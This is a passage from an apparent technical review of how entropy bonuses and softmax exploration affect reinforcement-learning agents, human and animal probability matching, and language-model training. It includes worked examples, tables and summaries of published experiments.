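An entropy bonus can cause a similar-looking failure for a different reason. In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, SAC headed for the state where every action loses, while PPO headed for the state where a narrow range of actions wins.

In the good state, actions within a range of width 0.2 earn 1 point and the rest lose 20, while every action in the bad state loses 1. With α at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the values at the first choice are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one. Half of the first actions lead to each state, so the probability of the losing branch under the best MaxEnt policy is

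e^(−0.304) / [e^(−0.304) + e^(−0.603)] = 57%.

The policy's average reward is about −0.15, although a policy that always took the good branch and then acted precisely would earn 1.

The penalty of 20 is large enough to keep the policy in the narrow range once it reaches the good state, where it misses that range only about once in 150 million choices. The good state loses value because the policy has to be so precise there that it collects little entropy. The following table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time.

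| Version | Probability of the losing branch |
|---|---|
| Original example | 57% |
| Penalty for a miss in the good state raised from 20 to 2,000 | 57% |
| Winning range narrowed from 0.2 to 0.02 | 93% |
| Winning range widened from 0.2 to 0.4 | 40% |
| Penalty in the bad state raised from 1 to 3 | 16% |
| Penalty in the bad state raised from 1 to 10 | 0.02% |

The failure therefore occurs because the safe range is narrow, and no penalty for missing that range can fix it. A larger penalty on the losing branch does help, because it widens the gap at the first choice. The two branches become equally likely when the bad state loses 1.3 points. However, the designer has to know which branch is the losing one, and in a real control problem that branch may be a vague region of states from which the agent cannot recover.

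SAC did worse in practice than expected from the 57% figure. Its policy is a single bell curve, squeezed to fit the range of allowed actions, which is poorly suited to splitting choices between two branches. In the good state, the learned curve was also much narrower than the winning range, so it collected less entropy than it could have. With the learned curves, the values at the first choice were about −1.7 for the good branch and −0.5 for the bad one. The centre of SAC's policy settled in the middle of the losing half, and almost every attempt ended in a loss.

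Always taking the policy's most probable action would not help here either. That action was safe at any temperature in the earlier single-choice examples, but here it lies in the losing half because the value of future entropy has reversed the ranking of the branches.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen in any problem with continuous actions. For any state and any pattern of behaviour, however bad, one can add states to the problem so that the best MaxEnt policy follows that pattern in the chosen state and behaves as before in the other original states. With suitable rewards in the added states, the policy that earns the most reward does not change.

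The construction puts an intermediate state in front of each state the agent could reach next. In the intermediate state, one range of actions leads to that next state and another leads to a dead end. Adjusting the widths of the two ranges and the reward at the dead end can give each intermediate state any soft value, and so make any first action look attractive. Doing this in every state can make the best MaxEnt policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem.

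The theorem concerns the best policy under the MaxEnt objective, so more training or better exploration would not avoid the problem. But it shows only that such cases exist. The proof adds states chosen to mislead, and it gives no estimate of how often real tasks have a similar structure.

### Vehicles, a quadrotor and a walking robot

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs in more realistic tasks by comparing SAC (α = 0.2) with PPO without an entropy bonus. They ran each algorithm from five random starting points.

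In the first task, the agent steers a simulated car along a curve at high speed and loses reward for straying from the track or falling behind a moving target. In the second, it sets the speeds of a quadrotor's four propellers to follow a straight path. In the third, it controls the eight leg joints of a small four-legged robot. PPO learned better policies than SAC in all three.

SAC quickly learned to fly a simplified quadrotor in which the agent controls only the total thrust and the forward tilt. When the agent had to control all four propellers separately, SAC failed every time, while PPO still succeeded. Full control leaves many more ways to lose balance, so good actions make up a smaller share of the available actions.

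Zhang and colleagues also looked at single decisions. During SAC's training, they trained a second network on the same data to estimate action values without the entropy of later choices. In one state, where the car was about to leave the track, these values were high only for a small set of actions that braked and steered back, as PPO did. When entropy was included, a broad range of other actions had higher values, and SAC steered further off the track. In a similar state, SAC gave the quadrotor too little thrust to stay up.

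SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, including how they reuse past data, so comparing them cannot by itself establish that entropy is the cause. A modified version of SAC, called SAC-AdaEnt, provides a better test. It compares the two sets of values in each state and uses the ordinary ones when the two sets differ too much. This change removes only the entropy of later choices and still counts the entropy of the current one. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

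| Task | SAC, α = 0.2 | SAC with automatic α | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2,004 (868) | −1,552 (637) | −1,250 (725) |
| Quadrotor | −475 (245) | −667 (233) | −248 (45) |
| Hopper | 3,484 (324) | 2,572 (901) | 3,285 (958) |

On the quadrotor, SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved the loss and made the results much more consistent. The improvement on the car is less certain because it is smaller than the spread between results. Adjusting α automatically helped on the car but made the quadrotor worse. Automatic adjustment sets one α for all states, so it cannot lower α only at the few moments that require precision. Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical method, because properly comparing the two sets of values is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

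SAC outperformed PPO on three other tasks, including the hopping robot. In one of them, the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. It gains reward for moving closer, loses 200 points for hitting the wall and earns 500 for reaching the goal. PPO learned to move up to the wall and stopped exploring before it found a way around. SAC's entropy bonus kept it trying other directions, and it reached the goal. A wide spread of actions can therefore help an agent find a better route, even though it ruins precise manoeuvres.

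These experiments measured total reward, not how often an agent took a particular penalised action, and they did not vary the size of the penalties. The evidence that narrowness causes the failures is therefore strongest in the small example, where the claim follows from the calculation. The evidence is indirect for the car and the quadrotor, though the results from the simplified quadrotor and SAC-AdaEnt both support the claim.

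### Scoring a policy with and without its noise

A researcher can measure how many failures come from random choices by testing the same trained policy twice, first with its usual noise and then always taking the most probable action. Both tests should use the same starting states, with no further learning in between. If an agent fails in 5% of episodes with noise and 1% without it, removing the noise would prevent four fifths of the failures. The rest would need a different remedy, such as better value estimates.

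Most of the experiments above report only one of these scores, but for the small examples the other is easy to calculate.

| Policy | Average score with noise | Score without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the cliff, ε = 0.1 | About −50 | −13 |
| SARSA on the cliff, ε = 0.1 | About −25 | −15 or −17 |
| Best MaxEnt policy in the two-branch example | −0.15 | −1 |

In the cliff task, exploration noise causes every fall. SARSA scores higher than Q-learning with this noise but lower without it. A designer may reasonably prefer Q-learning if they will switch off exploration after training, but should prefer SARSA if the agent must keep exploring.

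In the two-branch example, removing the noise makes the result worse, because the noisy policy takes the good branch 43% of the time, while always choosing the most probable action leads to the bad one. Comparing scores with and without noise can therefore miss the harm that an entropy bonus does through the learned values. To detect that harm, a researcher would have to train a second agent with a smaller bonus or, as Zhang and colleagues did, estimate the values without future entropy.

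An agent can also come to rely on its noise. In another grid from Leike and colleagues, the agent chooses between two boxes, and an opponent puts the reward in the one the agent seems less likely to pick. The best response is to choose at random. The Q-learning version of Rainbow cannot learn a random policy. Instead, it learned to walk straight into a wall until its exploration noise moved it left or right. This worked reasonably well early in training, but by the end ε had fallen to 0.01, so the chance of a sideways move was only 0.5% per step and the strategy performed poorly. With no noise, the agent would push against the wall for the whole episode.

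Failures counted during training can't replace the two scores. On an island grid, where stepping into the water ends the episode, Rainbow and a second agent, A2C, both learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Rainbow's exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 of a million steps, so its total mixes early moves made before it had learned about the water with random moves made after.

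The whisky grid shows why the test without noise has to match how the agent will be used. If the researcher removed all randomness, including the randomness that the whisky causes, an agent that has learned to drink the whisky would score 51 and appear to beat the agent that walks around the flask and scores 44. If the researcher switches off only the ordinary exploration, the whisky-drinking agent still drinks, and then has to find the gold with 90% of its moves chosen at random.

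## Experiments with people and animals on probability matching

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied a similar habit in people, who often keep choosing an option long after they could have learned that another is rewarded more often. In the standard experiment, a person predicts several hundred times whether a ball will appear on the left or the right of a screen. The ball appears on one side with probability 70% and on the other with probability 30%, regardless of earlier trials, and each correct prediction earns a small reward. The best strategy, called maximising, is to predict the more frequent side every time, which is correct 70% of the time. Many people instead predict the two sides in roughly the proportions in which the ball appears. This is called probability matching, and it is correct only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

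The worse option in this experiment carries no explicit penalty. If a correct prediction earns 1 point, choosing the worse option loses an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points compared with choosing the better one. Matching means choosing it 30% of the time, so it loses only 0.12 points per choice compared with maximising. Whether the same person would keep choosing an option that brought heavy losses depends on why people match, and psychologists disagree about that.

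### Probability matching and the matching law

Probability matching is easy to confuse with the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed after experiments with animals. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, state the law for options 1 and 2 as

N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) = I₁ / (I₁ + I₂),

where N is the number of times the animal has chosen an option and I is the total reward it has received from it. An option's share of the choices equals its share of the income. Put another way, every option that the animal still uses pays the same average reward per choice.

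A person who matches probabilities breaks this law. Out of 100 choices, 70 go to the better option and yield about 49 rewards, while the other 30 yield about 9. The better option gets 70% of the choices but supplies 84% of the rewards. Someone who maximises obeys the law, because the better option gets all the choices and supplies all the rewards.

The matching law and maximising lead to different choices when rewards depend on earlier choices. In an example from Sakai and Fukai, option 1 is always rewarded if the last choice was option 2 and never if it was option 1. Option 2 is rewarded 20% of the time after option 1 and 40% of the time after itself. An agent that ignores its last choice satisfies the matching law by taking option 1 on 75% of trials, for an average reward of 0.25 per choice. Taking option 1 on only 25% of trials would average 0.45, and strict alternation would average 0.6.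 In simulations, an actor-critic, which adjusts its action probabilities directly with the help of learned values, settled at the matching law's 75%, while Q-learning did not.

Animals follow the matching law only approximately. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026) describes a generalised version that raises the ratio of rewards to a power, typically about 0.8 in animals. If one source gives rewards four times as often as another, the animal chooses it about three times as often. In *Matching provides efficient decisions*, Kubanek (2024) simulated choices that follow the generalised law in many environments and found that they produced high or nearly optimal rewards after a single evaluation of the options. This may help explain why animals follow the law, but it is not evidence that they match probabilities in the 70/30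 task.

Eysenbach and Levine list ducks and ants among the species that match probabilities. Groups of these animals spread over feeding sites in proportion to the food at each. A site becomes less rewarding as more animals arrive, so spreading out can give every animal the same intake. This fits the matching law's equal returns, and no individual has to choose a site that is worse for it.

### What people and baboons do

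In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) gave people and Guinea baboons closely matched versions of the task. The people chose between two or three shapes and earned money for each correct choice. One shape was correct 70% of the time, and when there were three shapes, the other two were each correct 15% of the time.

The researchers classified each person by their last 60 choices. They counted people who chose the best shape at least 94% of the time as maximising, those who chose it between about 57% and 81% of the time as matching, and those in between as over-matching.

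| Task | People | Maximising | Over-matching | Matching or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes, 240 trials | 20 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Two shapes, 480 trials | 39 | 13 | 8 | 18 |
| Three shapes, 240 trials | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Three shapes, 480 trials | 39 | 26 | 6 | 7 |

Many people did not match even with two shapes, and most maximised with three. The categories describe how often people chose the best shape, not how they decided, so a softmax policy that chose it 80% of the time would count as matching.

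The baboons touched shapes on a screen for pellets of wheat. After a wrong choice they saw a green screen and waited three seconds. Their choices resembled matching in the first 240 trials, but by the end of 2,400 trials every baboon maximised with both two and three shapes.

In another version, a wrong choice led to a correction trial in which only the right shape remained, and touching it earned the reward. People behaved as before, although their mistakes no longer lost them money. Only 2 of 13 baboons still maximised. Most of the others kept touching the same place on the screen, whatever shape appeared there, so their choices between shapes were close to random.

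The baboons chose roughly as a softmax policy would. The correction trial reduces the value gap between the options from 0.4 pellets to the small effort of an extra touch, and a softmax policy chooses almost evenly when the gap is that small. The people's results are harder to explain this way, unless they cared more about being right than about the money.

The tendency to match does not simply rise or fall with a species' intelligence. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that more intelligent creatures match more, and cite an experiment in which Yale students matched while rats maximised. But Saldana and colleagues report that cockroaches, fish and pigeons match, while monkeys and young children tend to maximise. Some of the apparent differences between species may come from how the experiments were run, since experimenters often give animals food and thousands of trials, while many human participants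 get a few hundred trials and no reward beyond being right.

### Payment, feedback and practice

More practice makes people maximise more, up to a point. Doubling the number of trials in the two-shape task raised the share of maximisers from 25% to 33%, but Saldana and colleagues found no clear improvement over the last 240 trials. Most people who had not settled on the best shape by then would probably not have done so with more trials alone.

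Payment and feedback seem to help too. *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention* (2016) reports a task in which people divided their attention between two stimuli, one of which was three times as likely as the other to be useful. The 15 people who received neither payment nor feedback divided their attention more evenly than the three-to-one split that matching would produce, while the 17 who received both leaned towards maximising. Because the groups differed in both payment and feedback, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

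People can perform poorly when they have no incentive to maximise. In an experiment described in *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* (2012), people correctly predicted the next stimulus 42% of the time. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had always named the most frequent one.

In *Learning predictive statistics from temporal sequences* (2017), people stayed closer to matching when they had to learn only how often each symbol appeared, and moved towards maximising when the next symbol depended on the one or two before it. As with the third shape, people maximised more when the task was more complicated. If matching were just a failure to work out the answer, one would expect them to maximise less.

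### Why people match

The most influential explanation is that people look for patterns. Few sequences in ordinary life are completely random, so a person may suspect that the ball follows some rule and test guesses about it. Someone following a rule that reproduces the sequence will choose the rarer side 30% of the time. Saldana and colleagues favour this explanation because a third shape makes patterns harder to find, and people may then stop looking. They also cite studies in which people maximised more after learning that the sequence was random, and in which those who matched did better when there was a pattern.

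One objection to the idea that people match probabilities because they are looking for a pattern is that they could always predict the more common outcome while they look, and change strategy only after finding a pattern. Another is that people still match when they see only the overall frequencies and predict a whole batch of outcomes at once, so they have no sequence to search.

According to a rival account, people match because it is the first answer that comes to mind. When asked to guess ten rolls of a die with seven green faces and three red ones, they expect about seven greens and three reds, and predict that mix. Many recognise maximising as better once someone shows it to them. But Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, point out that most of the evidence for this account comes from tasks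 without feedback after each choice. They expect repeated rewards to make choices more habitual and weaken the influence of first intuitions.

Their own explanation uses reinforcement learning. They had 84 young adults make 300 predictions each in the 70/30 task. Over the last 100 trials, participants chose the more frequent side 77% of the time on average, somewhat more than exact matching. The researchers then fitted a model in which the probability of choosing that side is

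1 / [1 + exp(−θ(E₁ − E₀))],

where E₁ and E₀ are the learned values of the more and less frequent sides. This is a softmax policy, and θ is one divided by the temperature. After each trial the model shrinks the old values and adds 1 to the value of the side where the ball appeared. It can also keep separate values for different recent histories, such as "left, then right", which is how it searches for patterns.

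Shrinking the old values gives recent outcomes more influence, and this alone can produce matching. If one side comes up 70% of the time, a person who always predicts the last outcome will choose that side 70% of the time. A person who goes by the majority of the last three outcomes will choose it 78.4% of the time. With a longer memory, the choices approach maximising.

Feher da Silva and colleagues estimated that exploration, meaning the randomness of the softmax, impaired performance by 19%, while recency impaired it by 13% and pattern search by only 6%. About 85% of the participants appeared to search for patterns, but most of those used only the last one or two outcomes. On this account, the search is too simple to impair performance much by itself.

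The separate percentages need careful interpretation because exploration and recency interact in the model. Choices stay random over many trials only because old values shrink. If each trial multiplies the old values by 0.9, θ is 0.3 and there is no pattern search, the values differ by about 4 on average, and the model chooses the more frequent side roughly three quarters of the time. If old values never shrink, the difference grows by about 0.4 per trial, and by the end of 300 trials the same θ gives almost pure maximising.

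The term "exploration" is also somewhat misleading here. The participants saw where the ball appeared whether or not they had predicted it, so choosing the rarer side taught them nothing extra. In the model, exploration is any variation in choice that the learned values do not explain. That variation could come from boredom, slips or guesses about patterns that the model cannot represent.

The simplest rule, to repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss, agreed with 65% of predictions in the last 100 trials. Someone who chose the more frequent side 77% of the time, regardless of the last outcome, would agree with the rule on 0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 0.3 = 61% of trials, so the rule explains less than the 65% suggests.

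Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021), in *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding*, offer another learning account, based on how people respond to failures. In their matching model, each trial moves q, the probability of choosing the better option, a small fraction of the way towards 1 if that option would have been rewarded and towards 0 otherwise. The average movement is proportional to 0.7 − q, so q settles near 70%. If the learner ignores failures and learns only from successes, the average movement is proportional to 0.4 × q × (1 − q). This is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the learner moves towards maximising.

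Szlak and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two models to people's choices and found that each person's position between them was fairly consistent across nine versions of the task. In brain scans of 60 participants, a midbrain region involved in learning from reward responded more strongly to unexpectedly bad outcomes in those who matched more. This correlation fits the model but does not establish that the response causes matching.

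According to one evolutionary argument, matching is the best policy for a population, though not for an individual. Suppose that each year only one of two nesting sites survives, the first with probability 70%, and every animal at the other site dies. If all the animals choose the first site, the population dies out in the first year that site fails. If a share q choose the first site, long-run growth depends on 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. Saldana and colleagues object that this does not explain why children and other primates maximise, or why adults do so when there are three options. The laboratory task also differs from the nesting example because a wrong prediction isn't fatal.

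### Is matching the same as maximum-entropy learning?

Eysenbach and Levine claim that probability matching is equivalent to MaxEnt RL. This is true in the sense that a MaxEnt policy matches, as closely as it can, a target that weights each course of action by the exponential of its total reward. But that target generally differs from the probabilities that each option yields a reward.

In the 70/30 task with 1 point per success and α at 1, the softmax formula gives the better option a probability of

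exp(0.7) / [exp(0.7) + exp(0.3)] = 60%.

Exact matching requires the reward for each option to be the logarithm of its probability, because exp(log 0.7) is 0.7. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, makes the same point about neural networks, whose softmax outputs equal the correct probabilities if the inputs to the softmax are logarithms of the right quantities. But when people win coins for correct predictions, their rewards are not the logarithms of the options' probabilities.

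With a suitable temperature, softmax can reproduce probability matching in a single task. When the value gap is 0.4 and matching requires odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the better option, τ must be 0.4 / log(7/3), or about 0.47. At that temperature, softmax and matching give similar choice rates for some other probabilities, but different ones when the stakes change.

| Task | Better option under true matching | Better option under softmax, τ = 0.47 |
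|---|---|---|
| 60/40, 1 point for a success | 60% | 60% |
| 70/30, 1 point | 70% | 70% |
| 80/20, 1 point | 80% | 78% |
| 90/10, 1 point | 90% | 84% |
| 70/30, 2 points | 70% | 84% |
| 70/30, 1 point for a success, −1 for a failure | 70% | 84% |
| 70/30, 10 points | 70% | 99.98% |

Experiments that vary only the probabilities can hardly distinguish matching from a softmax rule. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024) uses a flexible form of matching, with an exponent that makes choices more or less decisive, and reports that a softmax rule behaved much the same. It also tested a rule that chooses the best response at the same rate in all conditions, as an epsilon-greedy agent does, but this rule was not the best fit for any participant. People make fewer bad choices when one option is clearly better, so their errors are not just constant noise.

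The study by Szlak and colleagues comes closer to a real test because its nine conditions varied the payoffs as well. On each trial, people chose one of two shapes. The better one had a good outcome 85%, 75% or 65% of the time, and the other had one 15%, 25% or 35% of the time, respectively. A good outcome was worth 1 point in some conditions and 3 points in others, while in the rest a bad outcome lost 1 point and a good outcome avoided the loss. Each pair of shapes appeared for 50 trials, and the analysis used 71 people's choices from the last 25, when learning had levelled off.

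People chose the better shape more often than they would under exact matching. Averaged over the payoffs, they chose it 92.5% of the time when its chance was 85%, 87.7% when it was 75% and 73.7% when it was 65%. A softmax policy with a temperature of 0.27 and a gap in points of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 would choose it 93%, 86% and 75% of the time, which is close for a rule with only one adjustable number.

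But that calculation treats every good outcome as worth 1 point, and the softmax rule fails when larger payoffs are counted at their full value. People chose the better shape 86.8% of the time for 1 point and 82.2% of the time for 3 points. Under the softmax rule, tripling the payoff gap between the shapes should have raised the rate from 86.8% to more than 99%. Results in the loss conditions did not differ clearly from those in either gain condition.

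These results could be reconciled if people judge outcomes relative to the stakes of the current task. A gap of 1.5 points when a success earns 3 would then feel like a gap of 0.5 when it earns 1. This would make choices sensitive to probabilities but not to the size of the payoffs, and it resembles how some training programs rescale rewards. Szlak and colleagues did not test this conjecture, and participants may not have cared about the difference, since three points were worth less than a third of an Israeli shekel.

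Other evidence suggests that payoffs do matter. Feher da Silva and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people predicted more accurately when rewards were larger, or when they lost from wrong choices as well as gaining from correct ones. A softmax policy with a fixed temperature would do the same, because adding a loss of 1 point for wrong choices to a gain of 1 point for correct ones doubles the difference in expected payoff between the two options. These results count against exact matching, which should not respond to stakes, but they do not show that the softmax temperature that fits people's choices stays fixed when the stakes change.

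### Searching for a hidden goal

Eysenbach and Levine also work out the best random policy for a search such as the earlier one for a cookie in one of two jars. Suppose the agent believes that the cookie is in the left jar with probability 70%. It looks in one jar at a time until it finds the cookie, and on every attempt it chooses the left jar with the same probability q. If the cookie is on the left, the search takes 1/q attempts on average, and if it is on the right, 1/(1 − q). The expected number of attempts is

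0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q).

Always looking in the left jar makes the second term infinite. The sum is smallest when q/(1 − q) equals the square root of 0.7/0.3, so the best policy chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability. It looks left about 60% of the time and needs 1.92 attempts on average. Looking left 70% of the time, to match the belief, takes an average of 2 attempts, the same as choosing each jar half the time.

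MaxEnt RL finds this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. Eysenbach and Levine confirmed this in simulations with five options, where the learner eventually needed the fewest possible attempts. Because they gave the learner rewards of exactly this form, they tested the algebra but not whether rewards in practical problems have this form. They acknowledge that their general proof does not specify how to obtain such a reward.

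The argument also depends heavily on the agent using the same policy at every attempt. An agent with a memory would look in the left jar first and then in the right one, needing only 1.3 attempts on average without choosing randomly. The physician in their other example has a memory and would not normally prescribe a drug again after it has failed. Random choice is useful in this setting if an agent cannot tell what it has already tried, or if a single attempt might miss a goal that is there.

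Penalising one of the jars gives a result that differs from both matching and an ordinary entropy bonus. If the penalty for a look in the right jar is c times that for a look in the left one, and the agent minimises the expected total penalty for finding the cookie, the same calculation gives odds of √(0.3 / (0.7c)) for looking in the right jar.

| Cost of looking right, relative to left | Best probability of looking right |
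|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 100 | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.65% |

The rate of looking in the expensive jar can approach zero as the cost rises, but it falls only with the square root of the cost, much more slowly than under a softmax policy. The agent has to keep looking there because the cookie may be in that jar and the search does not end until the cookie is found. If the agent could stop searching, it would do better to give up once the expected cost exceeded the value of the cookie. This argument therefore does not justify repeating a harmful action that the agent can avoid altogether.

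### Options that carry a heavy penalty

The accounts differ most about options with large penalties. Suppose that in the 70/30 task a success earns 1 point, and the worse option also loses L points whenever it fails. A subject who truly matches still chooses that option 30% of the time, because matching depends only on how often each option succeeds. The rate stays at 30% however large L is, so it is a floor in the sense used for trained policies.

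With a fixed temperature of 0.47, the softmax rate falls rapidly as L grows. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that people rescale values by the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. It uses a temperature of 0.27, which fits the data from Szlak and colleagues.

| Loss on failure, L | True matching | Softmax, fixed scale | Softmax, rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|
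| 0 | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| 1 | 30% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 10 | 30% | 0.00002% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 30% | Effectively zero | 7.0% |

Complete rescaling would also put a floor of about 7% on how often the penalised action is chosen, since the scale grows with the penalty. It is hard to believe that anyone would risk 1,000 points for 1 point that often, so rescaling probably breaks down at some size of loss. Eysenbach and Levine describe animals as matching by value, which means choosing actions in proportion to the utility they provide. That rule gives no answer here, because a probability cannot be proportional to a negative number.

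Human data that could distinguish between these predictions are scarce. The largest loss in the study by Szlak and colleagues was 1 point, a tenth of a shekel, and a wrong choice in the experiments by Saldana and colleagues lost people only a reward or some time. Feher da Silva and colleagues describe a relevant experiment by Plonsky and others, in which one option brought a gain 90% of the time and a loss 10% of the time, while the other gave nothing. After a loss, people chose the risky option more often than usual for several trials, and only later less often. They may have thought that another loss was unlikely so soon. A learner that lowered an option's value after each loss would instead choose the risky option less often right after a loss.

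*Craving money?* (2024) considers whether probability matching could explain a gambling bias known as "picking pennies". Someone who matched would bet 80% of the time when the chance of winning was 80%, and would do so from early in a session. The paper instead proposes that a craving builds up through repeated wins, in which case the bias would appear only later. Varying the size of the possible loss would also help test for matching. Suppose a bet has an 80% chance of winning 1 point and a 20% chance of losing 10, so its average value is −1.2 points. Someone who matched would still accept it 80% of the time, while a softmax policy with a temperature of 0.47 would accept it about 7% of the time. If the possible loss were 100 points, the softmax policy would practically never bet.

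An experiment could separate the three columns of the table by keeping the probabilities fixed and raising the loss from 1 to 10 to 100 points for the same people. Participants would need to know the size of the loss in advance, since otherwise they might choose the penalised option only because they had not yet experienced the loss. Pressing the wrong key could by itself produce a rate of 1%, so the experimenter would also have to tell these mistakes from deliberate choices, for example by asking for confirmation on some trials.

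## Experiments on entropy bonuses in language-model training

A language model chooses among about 150,000 actions each time it adds a token to its response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token added. The policy's choice of token is the only source of randomness in the process.

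The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The entropy coefficient α affects the logits during training, while the sampling temperature only divides them when a token is sampled. If training reached the optimum for a single choice, the logits would equal Q/α up to a constant, and sampling at a temperature of 1 would follow the softmax formula from the earlier examples.

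### One good token and 150,000 bad ones

Suppose one token is good and 150,000 others are each worth 1 point less. The bad tokens' combined probability is

150,000 / [150,000 + exp(1/α)].

| α | One particular bad token | All bad tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0006% | 87% |
| 0.08 | 0.0002% | 36% |
| 0.06 | 0.000006% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 0.03% |

With α at 0.1, the gap is ten times α. At the same ratio, the policy in the four-action example chose a penalised action 0.0015% of the time, but here the model picks a bad token 87% of the time. Halving α reduces this to 0.03%. Even at that rate, about 27% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one bad token.

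The bad tokens have half the total probability when the gap is α log 150,000, or about 11.9α. To keep their total probability at any given level, a designer therefore needs a gap 11.9α wider than if there were only one bad token. Reducing that probability tenfold five more times would require about the same increase in the gap.

In practice, researchers use much smaller coefficients, mostly between 0.0001 and 0.01, and a correct answer usually earns 1 point. If every bad token had a gap of 1, the formula would give them practically no probability. But the reward comes only at the end of the response, so a token's value is the chance that the response will still end in a correct answer. If a bad token lowers that chance from 60% to 57%, the gap is only 0.03. With α at 0.005, 150,000 such tokens would get most of the probability, since they would get half of it even at a gap of 0.06. With α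 at 0.001, they would get half at a gap of 0.012 and almost none at 0.03. On a question that the model never answers correctly, every token has a value of zero and nothing opposes the bonus. These figures are only a guide, since many training programs rescale the rewards.

### What a plain bonus did

A small change in the entropy bonus's coefficient can make a large difference. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Its entropy stayed under control with a coefficient of 0.001 but rose sharply by step 40 with 0.005. Before training, a few sensible tokens had nearly all the probability of being the first in the model's response to a competition problem. Afterwards, the probability was spread almost evenly across the vocabulary, and the model wrote mostly meaningless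 text.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, tested whether longer responses make the problem worse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and varied the maximum response length. At the shortest lengths, 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown, entropy coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy, but a coefficient of 0.01 already lowered accuracy on Countdown by 30 points.

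The benefit disappeared at higher token limits. On MATH, every coefficient lowered accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown with a limit of 512 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to nearly zero. Even a coefficient of 0.0001 no longer helped at that limit.

Huang and colleagues explain this with the accumulation formula given earlier for sequences of choices. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad, a response of 512 tokens avoids bad tokens 60% of the time, but one of 4,096 tokens does so only 1.7% of the time. However, their tests used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 70%, which would remove bad tokens with a total probability of only 0.1%. The lower scores must therefore have another cause as well. The bonus may have flattened the distribution so much that bad tokens entered the nucleus, or the model may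 have learned less because its training responses, which were sampled without this cut-off, were often broken.

The losses were small at mild coefficients. In the main comparison, on MATH with up to 8,192 tokens, a coefficient of 0.001 lowered the small model's accuracy from 57.04% to 56.64%, about 20 questions in 5,000. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by 0.14 points. There is therefore much better evidence that a strong bonus ruins long responses than that a weak one does any harm.

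### A bound and a test with 100,000 actions

Shen's bound on the reward lost to an entropy bonus gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble. In the notation used here, it is

ε² / (2αC) + αT log(N / M^(1/T)).

In this formula, ε measures how far training is from a point where the gradient vanishes, and C depends on the policy's probabilities. T is the maximum number of tokens in a response, N is the size of the vocabulary, and M is the number of optimal responses. The first term shrinks as training proceeds, but the second remains and is larger for larger T.

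With α at 0.002, a limit of 3,072 tokens and a single optimal response, the second term is about 73 points. A completely random response of that length would receive this much from the bonus, while a correct answer receives 1 point. The damage in practice is far smaller than the bound allows, partly because language-model training usually rewards only the entropy of each current token. Shen trained a model with this coefficient and length, and it averaged 45.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0% without the bonus.

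Shen also ran a simpler test in which the policy made a single choice from 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 actions were optimal and earned 1 point, 500 earned 0.2 and the rest earned nothing. To imitate a model that already has some knowledge, Shen gave the optimal actions and 500 random others higher starting logits on average. Over 20 runs, an ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 1 or 5 were.

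The softmax formula cannot explain this result. The coefficients were between 0.0005 and 0.0007, so a fully trained policy would almost never choose a worse action, and the second term of the bound is less than 0.01 points. The difficulty is more likely to be finding the good action. The starting values give an optimal action an average probability of about 0.0027%. If there is only one, it is chosen about once in 580 batches of 64 choices at first. Choosing evenly among all the actions would lower its probability to 0.001%, so a bonus that pushes the policy towards an even choice can make the good action harder to find.

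### How thin the tail is

Researchers call the mass of very unlikely tokens the tail. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in Qwen2.5-7B. On average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in the model's vocabulary had a probability above one in a million.

They argue that an entropy bonus acts mostly on the rarest tokens, because the entropy gradient contains the factor 1 + log π(a), which is largest in magnitude for those tokens. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 10,000 of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary can have a probability of 0.01% or more. At least 142,064 tokens are therefore rarer than that. Each has a factor of magnitude at least 8.2, and together these magnitudes add up to more than a million.

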